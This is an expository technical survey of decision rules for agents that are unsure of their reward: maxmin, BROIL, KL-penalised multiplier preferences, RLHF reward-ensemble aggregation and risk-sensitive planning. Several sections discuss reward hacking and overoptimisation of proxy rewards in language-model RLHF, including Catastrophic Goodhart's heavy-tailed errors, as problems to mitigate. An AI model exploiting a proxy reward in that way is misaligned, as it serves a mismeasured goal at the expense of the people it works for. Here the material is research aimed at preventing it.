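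Other recent methods need no posterior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward consistent with the designer's feedback and minimise the worst-case loss over that set. They use the worst case because they have no probabilities for computing an average. For planning, the loss under each reward is the shortfall from the best policy for that reward, so it includes missed opportunities as well as disasters.

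In the three-action example, the best action is the lava field under A, with a reward of 10, and the wet slope under B, with a reward of 5. Compared with the best action, the dry road can lose up to 6, and the other two can each lose up to 5. Tossing a coin to choose between the slope and the lava field reduces the worst expected loss to 2.5. Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is. If it is too high, the agent needs more feedback or has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

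Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set by a single number instead. They consider every reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. With rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, the worst-case return is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

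where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Take $r = 0.6$ and a policy with an average proxy reward of 1. If $\chi^2 = 1.25$, the policy is sure to beat the reference policy by at least 0.2. If $\chi^2 = 2$, it could do worse by 0.2. In places that the reference policy never visits, the correlation imposes no limit, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

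Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also penalises departures from the reference policy but doesn't optimise against this worst case. Across tasks that included traffic control and insulin dosing, their method had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. To limit excessive caution, they also tried a version that considers only rewards linear in known features. It did best against worst cases built from those features, but did less well when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

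### Unfamiliar good things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the main objection themselves: a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold. How serious this is depends on the decision rule. Suppose an unfamiliar tile has a 99% chance of being worth 100 and a 1% chance of being worth either −1 or −5,000, while going round it is worth 0.

| Rule | If the bad case costs 1 | If the bad case costs 5,000 |
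|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Crosses | Crosses |
| Maxmin | Goes round | Goes round |
| BROIL ($\alpha = 0.95$, $\lambda = 0.5$) | Crosses | Goes round |
| Cohen and Hutter's set ($\beta = 0.95$) | Crosses | Crosses |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Crosses 99% of the time | Crosses 2% of the time |

Maxmin gives up a near-certain 100 to avoid losing 1, which is hard to defend. BROIL and the rule that minimises the worst loss avoid this mistake and still guard against the larger danger. Cohen and Hutter's rule has the opposite problem at this level of $\beta$, because it drops the bad case and values the tile at 100, more than the neutral agent does. The objection is therefore much stronger against maxmin than against ambiguity aversion in general.

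One could also reply that the benefits an agent misses usually matter less than the disasters it avoids. Liaw and Plaut build this into their model because a single action can do unlimited harm but rarely brings unlimited benefit. Missed benefits still add up, however. Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that faces $T$ rounds, all at distance $T$ from anything familiar. If acting is good, the agent loses $T$ in total by never trying it. If acting is bad, the agent loses $LT - 1$ by trying it even once. No algorithm can guarantee that its loss grows more slowly than $T$ in both cases.

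Caution alone can't overcome this, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar terrain learns nothing about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution is to have the robot use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

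## Worst cases with a penalty for implausibility

An agent using maxmin gives up a near-certain 100 to avoid losing 1 because maxmin ignores how likely each hypothesis is. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule, called multiplier preferences, that is still based on the worst case but gives unlikely cases less influence. It suits someone who has a best guess at the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes such a person as finding other probabilities less plausible the further they are from the best guess.

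For an agent with a reward posterior, the rule works like a game against an imaginary adversary. For each action the agent considers, the adversary shifts probability between the reward hypotheses to make that action look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty of $\theta$ per unit of shift. A low $\theta$ therefore describes an agent that trusts its posterior very little.

### The KL divergence

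The size of a shift is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy. If the agent's own probabilities are $q_i$ and the adversary's are $p_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is the average, under the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each hypothesis's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and positive otherwise. Moving from even odds to 88% on one hypothesis gives a divergence of 0.33, and moving from even odds to certainty gives $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Becoming certain of a hypothesis that started at 1% gives $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. If $q$ assigns a hypothesis a probability of zero, raising it above zero makes the divergence infinite, so the adversary can't use that hypothesis.

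(The KL divergence isn't a true distance, because it depends on the direction. Moving from 88% back to even odds costs 0.43, not 0.33.)

### From the penalty to a formula

Let $g_i$ be an action's expected return if hypothesis $i$ is true, so that chance has already been averaged out. The agent values the action at

$$V = \min_p\;\Big[\sum_i p_i\, g_i + \theta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\Big]$$

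The adversary's probabilities must sum to 1, which we can enforce with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$g_i + \theta\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + 1\Big) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for $p_i$, and choosing $\nu$ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the adversary's best choice:

$$p_i^* = \frac{q_i\, e^{-g_i/\theta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\, e^{-g_j/\theta}$$

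This is a minimum because the expression in the brackets is convex in $p$. The adversary multiplies each probability by a factor that falls exponentially as the return rises, so the weight tilts toward hypotheses under which the action does badly. To find the value, note that $\log(p_i^*/q_i) = -g_i/\theta - \log Z$. The penalty is therefore $-\sum_i p_i^* g_i - \theta\log Z$, its first part cancels the expected return, and what remains is

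$$V = -\theta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-g/\theta}\big]$$

This is the certainty equivalent that the smooth ambiguity model gives with an exponential $\varphi$ and $\alpha = 1/\theta$, so taking the worst case with a KL penalty is the same rule as averaging with an exponential curve.

The table shows the effect of $\theta$ on the disputed action, which returns 10 or 0 under equally likely hypotheses. The last column gives the mean minus $1/(2\theta)$ times the variance, a common approximation that is exact when the returns are normally distributed across hypotheses.

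| $\theta$ | Value | Adversary's weight on the bad hypothesis | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.88 | 52% | 4.88 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 88% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | over 99.9% | −7.50 |

At $\theta = 5$, the expected return under the adversary's odds is 1.19, and the penalty adds 1.64. The dry road returns 4, so the robot prefers the lava field only if $\theta$ is above about 12.2. At $\theta = 1$, the approximation breaks down and gives a value below any return the action could have.

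The rule also handles the unfamiliar tile that has a 99% chance of being worth 100. At $\theta = 5$, the adversary incurs a penalty of about 23 for making the bad case certain. If the bad case is a loss of 1, the tile is still worth about 22, so the robot crosses it. If the bad case is a loss of 5,000, the tile is worth about −4,977, so the robot goes around it.

### Telling distrust from risk aversion

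Strzalecki shows that on bets with no known chances, such as the lava field, a person with multiplier preferences chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser would with the more concave utility function $-e^{-u/\theta}$, where $u$ is the person's original utility. Someone who sees only these choices can't tell whether the person distrusts the probabilities or just dislikes risk.

Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion can lead to different choices when a route's chances are known. Suppose one robot has multiplier preferences with $\theta = 5$, and another trusts its posterior completely but has the utility function $-e^{-G/5}$ for returns $G$. Both value the lava field at 2.83 and would take the dry road instead. The wet slope has an expected return of 5 under each hypothesis, so the first robot's adversary can't lower that expectation by shifting probability between hypotheses, and the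 robot values the slope at 5. The second robot values it at 2.83, the same as the lava field. If all three routes are open, the first robot takes the slope and the second takes the road.

Strzalecki derives multiplier preferences by adding Savage's sure-thing principle to a broad family of penalised worst-case rules. This seems odd for a model of ambiguity aversion, because many of Ellsberg's subjects violated that principle. With Ellsberg's two urns there is no conflict, because the model ranks the half-and-half urn, which offers a known chance, above the other, which doesn't. With the single urn, whether the model can reproduce the usual choices depends on how we describe the unknown. It can if the unknown fact is the mix of black and yellow balls and the draw is a known chance given that mix, but not if the unknown fact is the colour of the ball, because then no known chances are involved.

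An engineer has to make a similar decision about what the adversary may change. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) compares an adversary who can distort the whole distribution of outcomes with one who can distort only the weights on the hypotheses. Only the second produces the smooth model's aversion to ambiguity. The first could also change the odds that the robot's wheels slip, which would lower the wet slope to 2.83 at $\theta = 5$. An engineer who applies the formula to the overall distribution of returns therefore gets a robot that is averse to all spread. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* calls the same formula risk-sensitive preferences and presents it as an extra adjustment for risk by someone who has a single probability distribution and no apparent doubts about it.

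### Combining reward models

Developers of language models also have to decide what to do with conflicting reward hypotheses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. They then adjust the language model, which is the policy $\pi$, so that its responses score highly. Usually they also penalise it for moving away from a reference version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

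$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is a response, $r(y)$ is its score, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}$.

A reward model overrates some responses, and training tends to find them, so developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores. Each model in the ensemble acts as a reward hypothesis. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that three popular ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of the multiplier formula.

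| Rule | Combined score | Relation to the formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | Limit as $\theta \to \infty$ | The disagreement between models doesn't matter |
| Worst member | Lowest score | Limit as $\theta \to 0$ | Any one model might be right, however many disagree with it |
| Variance penalty | Mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance | Exact for a normal distribution, with $\lambda = 1/(2\theta)$ | The scores form a bell curve |

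Expanding the formula in powers of $1/\theta$ shows what the variance penalty leaves out:

$$V = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\theta^2} - \dots$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores. The third moment $\kappa_3$ is negative if a few scores are far below the rest and positive if a few are far above.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, of which eight rate a response highly and two flag it as bad. If those scores are 10 and 0, the formula gives 5.88 at $\theta = 5$, and the variance penalty gives 6.4. If instead two models give 10 and eight give 0, the formula gives 0.95 and the variance penalty gives 0.4. The variance is 16 in both cases, so the penalty is the same, although it should be larger when a minority warns against a response than when a minority praises it. At small $\theta$, the variance penalty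 instead lowers the score too much. At $\theta = 1$ it gives the first response 0, while the formula gives 1.61. At still lower $\theta$, the variance penalty gives a value below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no reweighting of the ten scores could produce.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. Five models aren't enough to estimate even the variance well (the typical relative error is about 71%), and estimates of the higher terms are worse. Applying the full formula to a few models also gives too high a value on average, since a small sample may miss rare low scores. A sensible precaution would be to check that the penalty doesn't exceed the gap between the mean and the lowest score. For the disputed action, the penalty exceeds that gap whenever $\theta$ is below 2.5.

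The pessimistic formula follows only if we choose to guard against an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive its mirror image, $\theta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\theta}]$, from a Bayesian account in which $e^{r/\theta}$ is the probability that a response counts as a success. This version raises an action's value when there is disagreement about its reward, and would give the disputed action a value of 7.17 for $\theta = 5$.

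### Penalising each response or the whole policy

These rules lower the score of each response separately, which can exaggerate the danger. Suppose one response is worth 10 under hypothesis A and 0 under B, and another is worth the reverse. At $\theta = 5$, each is worth 2.83, so a policy that gives each response half the time also appears to be worth 2.83. But this policy earns an average of 5 whichever hypothesis is true, as with the robot's coin toss between two routes. An adversary that must choose one set of odds for the whole policy cannot push its value below 5.

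Suppose a third response is worth 4 under both hypotheses. A developer who penalises each response separately will train the model to give that response, while one who penalises the whole policy will prefer an even mix of the other two. In the first case, the adversary shifts its odds toward B for one of those two responses and toward A for the other, much as Alice's robot, under the per-step rule, acts as if she minds both lava and moss.

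Under the even mix, half of the users still get a response worth 0. That is acceptable to someone who cares about the average across many users and is averse only to ambiguity, but a single user has an equal chance of getting 10 or 0. If the 0 stands for dangerous medical advice, risk aversion makes the response worth 4 look better.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both kinds of pessimism. One subtracts an uncertainty term from each response's reward, and the other includes the term in the policy's objective. The paper measures uncertainty relative to a reference point because people's comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

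Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, have the adversary choose a single reward function for the whole policy. Instead of a KL penalty for moving away from a posterior, the adversary pays for fitting the comparison data badly. Apart from an additional KL penalty on the policy, the policy's value is

$$\min_r\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] + \frac1\eta\, L(r)\Big]$$

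where $L(r)$ is the average misfit and $1/\eta$ is its price. Subtracting the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ removes arbitrary zero points, as in BROIL.

They prove that, under certain conditions, training against this adversary amounts to adding an imitation term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their smallest example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beat the second. Any policy that sometimes gives the first response and never gives the second is optimal under DPO, even if half the time it gives the third, which was not in the comparison. With the imitation term, the optimal policy always gives the first response.

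### Penalties on the policy

The usual KL penalty on a policy provides some protection against wrong rewards. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) study agents that get a bonus for acting more randomly. They prove that the reward plus the bonus equals the lowest expected return over a set of reward functions near the original. The set depends on the policy, so an adversary choosing rewards from it can see what the agent tends to do first.

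Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend this to KL penalties. In a single state, the penalised objective equals the expected reward after an adversary has subtracted $\Delta r(y)$ from each response's reward, subject to

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta r(y)/c} \le 1$$

The worst-case reduction in reward for a given policy is $\Delta r(y) = c\,\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The adversary therefore lowers the reward of responses that the policy gives more often than the reference does, and has to raise the reward of those it gives less often.

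With two responses whose rewards are 10 and 0, a reference policy that gives each half the time, and $c = 5$, the best policy gives the first response 88% of the time. The adversary then lowers the first reward by 2.83 and raises the second by 7.17, so both become 7.17 and changing the policy would not increase its expected reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues also correct a puzzling conclusion from Eysenbach and Levine's analysis, that the agent isn't robust even to the reward it trained on. A bonus for randomness and a penalty for leaving a uniform reference policy lead to the same behaviour, because they differ only by a constant. But the objective with the bonus can't serve as a guarantee, because it can be higher than the agent's return under the original reward, while the objective with the penalty is never higher than that return.

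This robustness doesn't depend on evidence about the reward. The reference policy and $c$ determine which changes the adversary can make, and those changes are the same whether ten reward models give similar scores or very different ones. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and every reward model scores the first at 5, while half score the second at 10 and half at 0. Both average 5, so a policy trained on the mean score with a KL penalty gives them equally often, however strong the penalty is. Adding a penalty on beliefs with $\theta = 5$ lowers the second response's score to 2.83, and with $c = 5$ the policy then gives the first response 61% of the time.

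*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) describes a related problem during training. If the policy is already less likely than the reference to give a bad response, the logarithm above is negative for that response, so the penalty becomes a bonus. The method therefore adds a separate penalty for reward uncertainty.

A KL penalty on the policy can also fail when the proxy makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy rewards with almost no gain in true utility, despite the penalty. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response with probability one in a million, and the proxy mistakenly scores that response at 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 100 to the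 average score but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. The paper also shows that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimizing with the penalty does improve true utility.

An experiment on summarising posts also shows the difference between the two penalties. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made a reward model pessimistic by training it to fit people's comparisons while giving low scores to a policy that exploits it. They then trained policies with and without a KL penalty, and a larger language model compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

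| Reward model | KL penalty on the policy | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the pessimistic model moved far from the reference and still did well, so distance from the reference wasn't harmful in itself. However, the best results of the two approaches are nearly equal, and they come from one small language model on one task.

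### Choosing θ

Hahami and colleagues set $\theta$ equal to the KL coefficient $c$, which saves a parameter. They acknowledge that the two needn't be equal, since $c$ limits how far the policy moves and $\theta$ expresses how far to trust the reward models. When they are equal, a developer who raises $c$ also makes the training objective less pessimistic about rewards. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead subtracts from each response's reward its uncertainty multiplied by a coefficient that the developer sets by hand.

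Strzalecki describes how to measure $\theta$ from a person's choices. We can infer the curvature of $u$ from the value the person places on a bet with known odds, and then infer $\theta$ from the value they place on the same bet on an urn with an unknown mix. If someone values a bet that pays 10 or nothing at 5 when the odds are known to be even and at 3.8 when the odds are unknown, $u$ is linear and $\theta$ is about 10.

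That number is only meaningful in the units of the original bets. If every reward doubles, $\theta$ must double too, or the agent becomes more cautious. $\theta$ must also change when the engineer divides a task differently. Suppose the robot crosses the lava in 100 steps, each worth 0.1 under A and 0 under B, and applies the formula separately to each step. With $\theta = 5$ the steps add up to 4.98, so the robot's caution has almost disappeared. Reducing $\theta$ to 0.05 brings the total back to 2.83. Hansen and Miao find the same effect when they divide time into ever shorter intervals, and they recommend shrinking the penalty in proportion.

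Giving the adversary a fixed budget of KL divergence instead of a penalty avoids the problem of units. A budget of 0.33 lets the adversary shift a probability from 50% to 88%, however large the rewards are. For any action, some value of $\theta$ gives the same shift, but that value changes with the stakes. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses such a budget and solves for the matching strength of the tilt, although its adversary reweights training losses, not reward hypotheses.

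The weight of the penalty for misfit can also depend on the amount of evidence. In the theory of Liu, Lu and colleagues, it grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data doubles it. That makes sense for uncertainty that the comparisons can reduce, but a larger data set that still contains no lava shouldn't make the robot more confident about lava.

Like a single $\varphi$, a single $\theta$ applies the same distrust to every part of the posterior. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to vary the distrust by starting from a set of probability models instead of one. The rule applies the multiplier formula to each model and takes the lowest value. The set represents doubt about which model is right, and $\theta$ represents the fear that all of them are wrong. If $\theta$ is infinite,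 the rule reduces to maxmin over the set.

Alice's robot could use a range of posteriors as its set. If the probability that she minds lava is between 0.4 and 0.6, the lava field's maxmin value is 4, which falls to 2.12 with the penalty at $\theta = 5$.

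## The case for one attitude to all uncertainty about the return

A robot that guards only against having the wrong reward function will take the wet slope, where it has an even chance of a return of 0. Its owner might object that a return of 0 is just as bad when the wheels slip as when Alice turns out to mind lava. On this view, the agent should apply one risk measure or one concave utility function to the whole distribution of returns, whatever causes the spread. It would then value the slope and the lava field equally and take the dry road.

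### Why the cause may not matter

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi. The direct route through the city is fastest on average but occasionally takes extremely long. The taxi doesn't know at first how heavy the day's traffic is, and chance events such as red lights and pedestrians can also delay it. The worst journeys combine heavy traffic with bad luck, and the passenger is equally late whichever caused the delay.

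Guarding against one source at a time can miss such combinations. Suppose another route runs along the edge of the lava field. The robot has an even chance of sliding onto the lava, and there is an even chance that Alice minds. The return is 0 if both happen and 10 otherwise. An agent that averages over chance and then takes the worst quarter of its reward hypotheses values this route at 5. An agent that takes the worst quarter of chance outcomes under each hypothesis and then averages over the hypotheses also values it at 5, so both agents prefer it to the dry road. But the robot slides and Alice minds in a quarter of all cases, and those are the worst cases, so an agent that applies CVaR to the whole distribution values the route at 0. This is a reason to guard against both sources, but it does not yet show that they should be weighed equally.

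The best reason for equal weights may be that nobody has to sort the uncertainties into chance and missing knowledge. Under the smooth ambiguity model, the value of the lava field depends on which of the two the engineer counts Alice's view as. With a single attitude, the value is the same either way. If the agent uses a utility function, it also satisfies Savage's postulates, so it never shows the pattern of choices that Ellsberg found.

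Rigter's *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) supports guarding only against a wrong model when a policy runs many times, because good and bad luck average out, as with the thousand robots. That approach ignores the risk of a bad result on any one run, which matters to a patient who gets a treatment only once.

These two positions are closer than they look, because a single attitude to uncertainty can lead to different choices depending on whether it applies to each run or to the total over many runs. If the robot will make 100 crossings and applies CVaR to its average return, counting only the worst 10% of cases, the wet slope is worth about 4.1, just above the dry road's 4, and the lava field is still worth 0. The robot then acts as if it were averse only to ambiguity, although it treats all spread in the average the same way. Part of the disagreement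 is therefore about whether the designer cares about each run or the total.

### Unknown transitions and unknown rewards

Researchers developed most of the algorithms for combining or separating the two uncertainties for agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities. Much of the mathematics also works for an unknown reward, but the agent's opportunities to learn are very different.

Let $h$ be the states and actions that the agent has seen so far. For a transition hypothesis $T$, Bayes' rule gives

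$$P(T \mid h) \;\propto\; P(T)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

so every step is evidence. If the robot starts with even odds between a slip rate of 50% and one of 5%, ten crossings without a slip move the odds to about 600 to 1 in favour of 5%. If the transitions are known and the reward is not, the product is the same for every reward hypothesis $R$, and

$$P(R \mid h) = P(R)$$

The robot can cross the lava a thousand times and still think it equally likely that Alice minds and that she doesn't. The reward it receives at each step comes from the proxy, which the robot already has, so it adds no information about the true reward. The posterior changes only if the history contains something that depends on the true reward, such as a complaint from Alice.

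Averaging also hides disagreement between reward hypotheses in a way that it doesn't for transition models. If two transition models disagree about where an action leads, their average still gives probability to both places, so an agent planning with it sees a spread of outcomes. But the average of two reward hypotheses that give lava 10 and 0 is just 5, with no spread. An engineer who gives the average reward to a risk-averse planner therefore gets a robot that is cautious about slipping but neutral to uncertainty about what Alice wants.

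### One value function per hypothesis

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from the formulas for risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, with $p_i$ as the probability of hypothesis $i$:

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[u(G)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i p_i\,u\big(\mathbb{E}_i[G]\big)$$

They describe the first as sensitive only to chance and the second as sensitive to uncertainty about the model. The second description is right, but the first is not, because the first objective penalises spread from both sources. With the exponential utility $-\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha x}$, the certainty equivalent of the first objective is approximately

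$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid i)\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid i]\big)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}\Big)$$

and the second objective drops the chance term. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the first objective values the lava field at 2.83, whereas an agent averse only to chance would value it at 5.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis prefer the second objective because in applications such as autonomous driving, they argue, systems are nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information. Their planning algorithm keeps a separate value function $V_i$ for each hypothesis and repeats three steps until nothing changes:

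$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i p_i\,u\big(Q_i(s,a)\big), \qquad V_i(s) = Q_i\big(s,\pi(s)\big)$$

The first step averages over chance within each hypothesis. The second applies the utility function across hypotheses and picks one action for all of them, since the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The third records how good that action is under each hypothesis.

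Because $V_i$ covers only future rewards, the algorithm is an approximation. Suppose again that Alice minds either lava or moss, but not both, and that the robot has just crossed lava. It can continue over moss, worth 6 or 0, or on the road, worth 2. Moss would bring the total to 6 under both hypotheses. But the algorithm ignores the reward from crossing lava, and with a square-root utility function the moss alone has a certainty equivalent of 1.5, so it chooses the road. To avoid this mistake, the algorithm would need to track the return already collected under each hypothesis.

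Eriksson and Dimitrakakis averaged results over about 100 runs in a grid world and found that more risk-seeking agents had more regret. The risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one, apart from a minor difference in how often it fell. This is unsurprising, because the agent learned about the world as it acted and soon had little uncertainty left.

A policy gradient version, also tested on option pricing, gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to $p_i e^{-\alpha \mathbb{E}_i[G]}$. This shifts weight toward hypotheses with low expected return, as the adversary does under multiplier preferences. Agents with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ behaved much like a neutral agent, but the one with $\alpha = 0.001$ was overly cautious. In theory the smallest $\alpha$ should give the least caution, so these differences may be due more to training noise than to the agents'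 attitudes to uncertainty. An agent that maximised CVaR over the hypotheses was also overly cautious.

The planning algorithm works unchanged when the reward is unknown, because the hypotheses can share the transitions $P$ and differ only in $R_i$. In the grid world, the agent already had beliefs about both rewards and transitions, but it updated them from rewards it observed, and Alice's robot doesn't observe any.

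### Separate weights for the two uncertainties

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, let the engineer set the two attitudes independently. Their agent learns a neural network model of the environment, with a probability distribution over the network's weights $W$. Random inputs to the network represent chance. The variance of the cost $c_t$ at step $t$ then splits into two parts:

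$$\mathrm{Var}(c_t) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid W]\big)}_{\text{epistemic},\; E_t} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_t\mid W)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric},\; A_t}$$

The policy minimises expected total cost plus a penalty

$$\sum_t \sqrt{\lambda_E^2\,E_t + \lambda_A^2\,A_t}$$

To estimate its uncertainty about the return, the agent draws several sets of network weights and simulates several runs with each. The variation in average return between sets is epistemic, and the variation in return among runs with the same set is aleatoric. The parameters $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_A$ set the agent's attitude to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty respectively, so equal values give a single attitude to both.

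In the three-action example, with returns instead of costs, the wet slope is worth $5 - 5\lambda_A$ and the lava field is worth $5 - 5\lambda_E$. The robot prefers the slope to the dry road if $\lambda_A$ is below 0.2, and the lava field to the dry road if $\lambda_E$ is below 0.2.

Depeweg and colleagues trained policies on records from simulated systems already running, so the data covered only a small part of what could happen. They measured each policy's average cost and its model bias, the gap between the model's predicted costs and the real ones. On a benchmark with features of industrial plants, a policy that ignored both epistemic uncertainty and chance had high cost and high bias. Penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off between the two measures, and adding a penalty for chance made it worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came with a weight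 of 7.5 on the penalty for chance, probably because the noisy regions were those where turbulence raised the average cost.

These results favour separate controls, since the useful setting differed between the two systems. However, neither measure records how bad the worst runs are. The experiments show that caution can improve average results when the model is wrong, which a neutral designer would also want, but they don't establish how much anyone should dislike bad luck.

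Eriksson and Dimitrakakis criticise the method for penalising the risk of individual rewards rather than the risk of the total. Depeweg and colleagues chose this deliberately, because low risk at every step implies low risk overall, but not the reverse. When rewards are unknown, penalising each step leads to the same per-step pessimism as in inverse reward design. At $\lambda_E = 1$, for example, the penalty reduces the value of the route over lava and moss from 6 to 0.

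Even an engineer who wants a single attitude to risk needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty to decide what to learn. Depeweg and colleagues compared an agent that collected data where its total uncertainty was highest with one that collected data where the epistemic part was highest. After 150 rounds on a noisy control problem, the second agent's model predicted new data better, with an average log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57. The first agent couldn't distinguish unfamiliar places from those that were only noisy. For Alice's robot, the slope and the lava field have equal variance, but if the robot already knows the slope's odds, it can learn something only by asking about the lava.

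The agent can apply the decomposition to unknown rewards by sampling reward hypotheses along with the network weights. But the engineer can't repeat the check for model bias, because that check compares predicted costs with real ones, and nobody can observe the true reward.

### One budget for beliefs and luck

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR once to the total return of an agent that learns as it acts. They treat the history as part of the state, so the agent plans knowing that its beliefs will change. This is called a Bayes-adaptive problem.

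They show that the CVaR over the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases equals the expected return after an adversary has changed both the agent's beliefs and its luck. The adversary multiplies the prior probability of each transition hypothesis $T$ by a factor $\delta(T)$. Under each hypothesis, it also multiplies the probability of every transition by a factor $\xi_T$. The probabilities must still sum to 1, and for every hypothesis and every history of $H$ steps,

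$$\delta(T)\;\xi_T(s_0,a_0,s_1)\cdots\xi_T(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H) \;\le\; \frac1\tau$$

The adversary thus has a single limit on how far it can change the probabilities of hypotheses and outcomes together. With $\tau = \tfrac14$, it can make any combination of hypothesis and outcome up to four times as likely. On the route along the edge of the lava field, it doubles both the probability that Alice minds and the probability of a slide, which makes the bad case certain. BROIL's adversary can change only the probabilities of the hypotheses.

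Rigter and colleagues find a policy by treating the problem as a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. The state includes the remaining budget. The algorithm searches the tree of possible moves by simulating many games.

In one test, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is the same in every round but unknown, with a prior average of 10 in 11. In the other test, the agent chooses a car's route over four types of road with unknown travel times. The table gives results from 2,000 runs of each.

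| Method | Betting: average | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: average | Driving: worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 59.4 | 0 | 50.2 | 5.6 |
| Maximise CVaR over the worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 23.5 |
| Same CVaR, using the average model | 15.7 | 0 | 30.1 | 20.7 |

The cautious bettor almost never bets, so it gives up more than four fifths of the average return. The last row shows why the agent has to keep its hypotheses separate instead of averaging them into one model. If each round were an independent bet with a 10 in 11 chance of winning, the chance of losing all six would be less than one in a million. Under the actual prior it is 1.9%, because a game that is unfavourable in one round is unfavourable in every round. An agent that plans with the average model underestimates this risk, and in its worst 3% of runs it lost everything.

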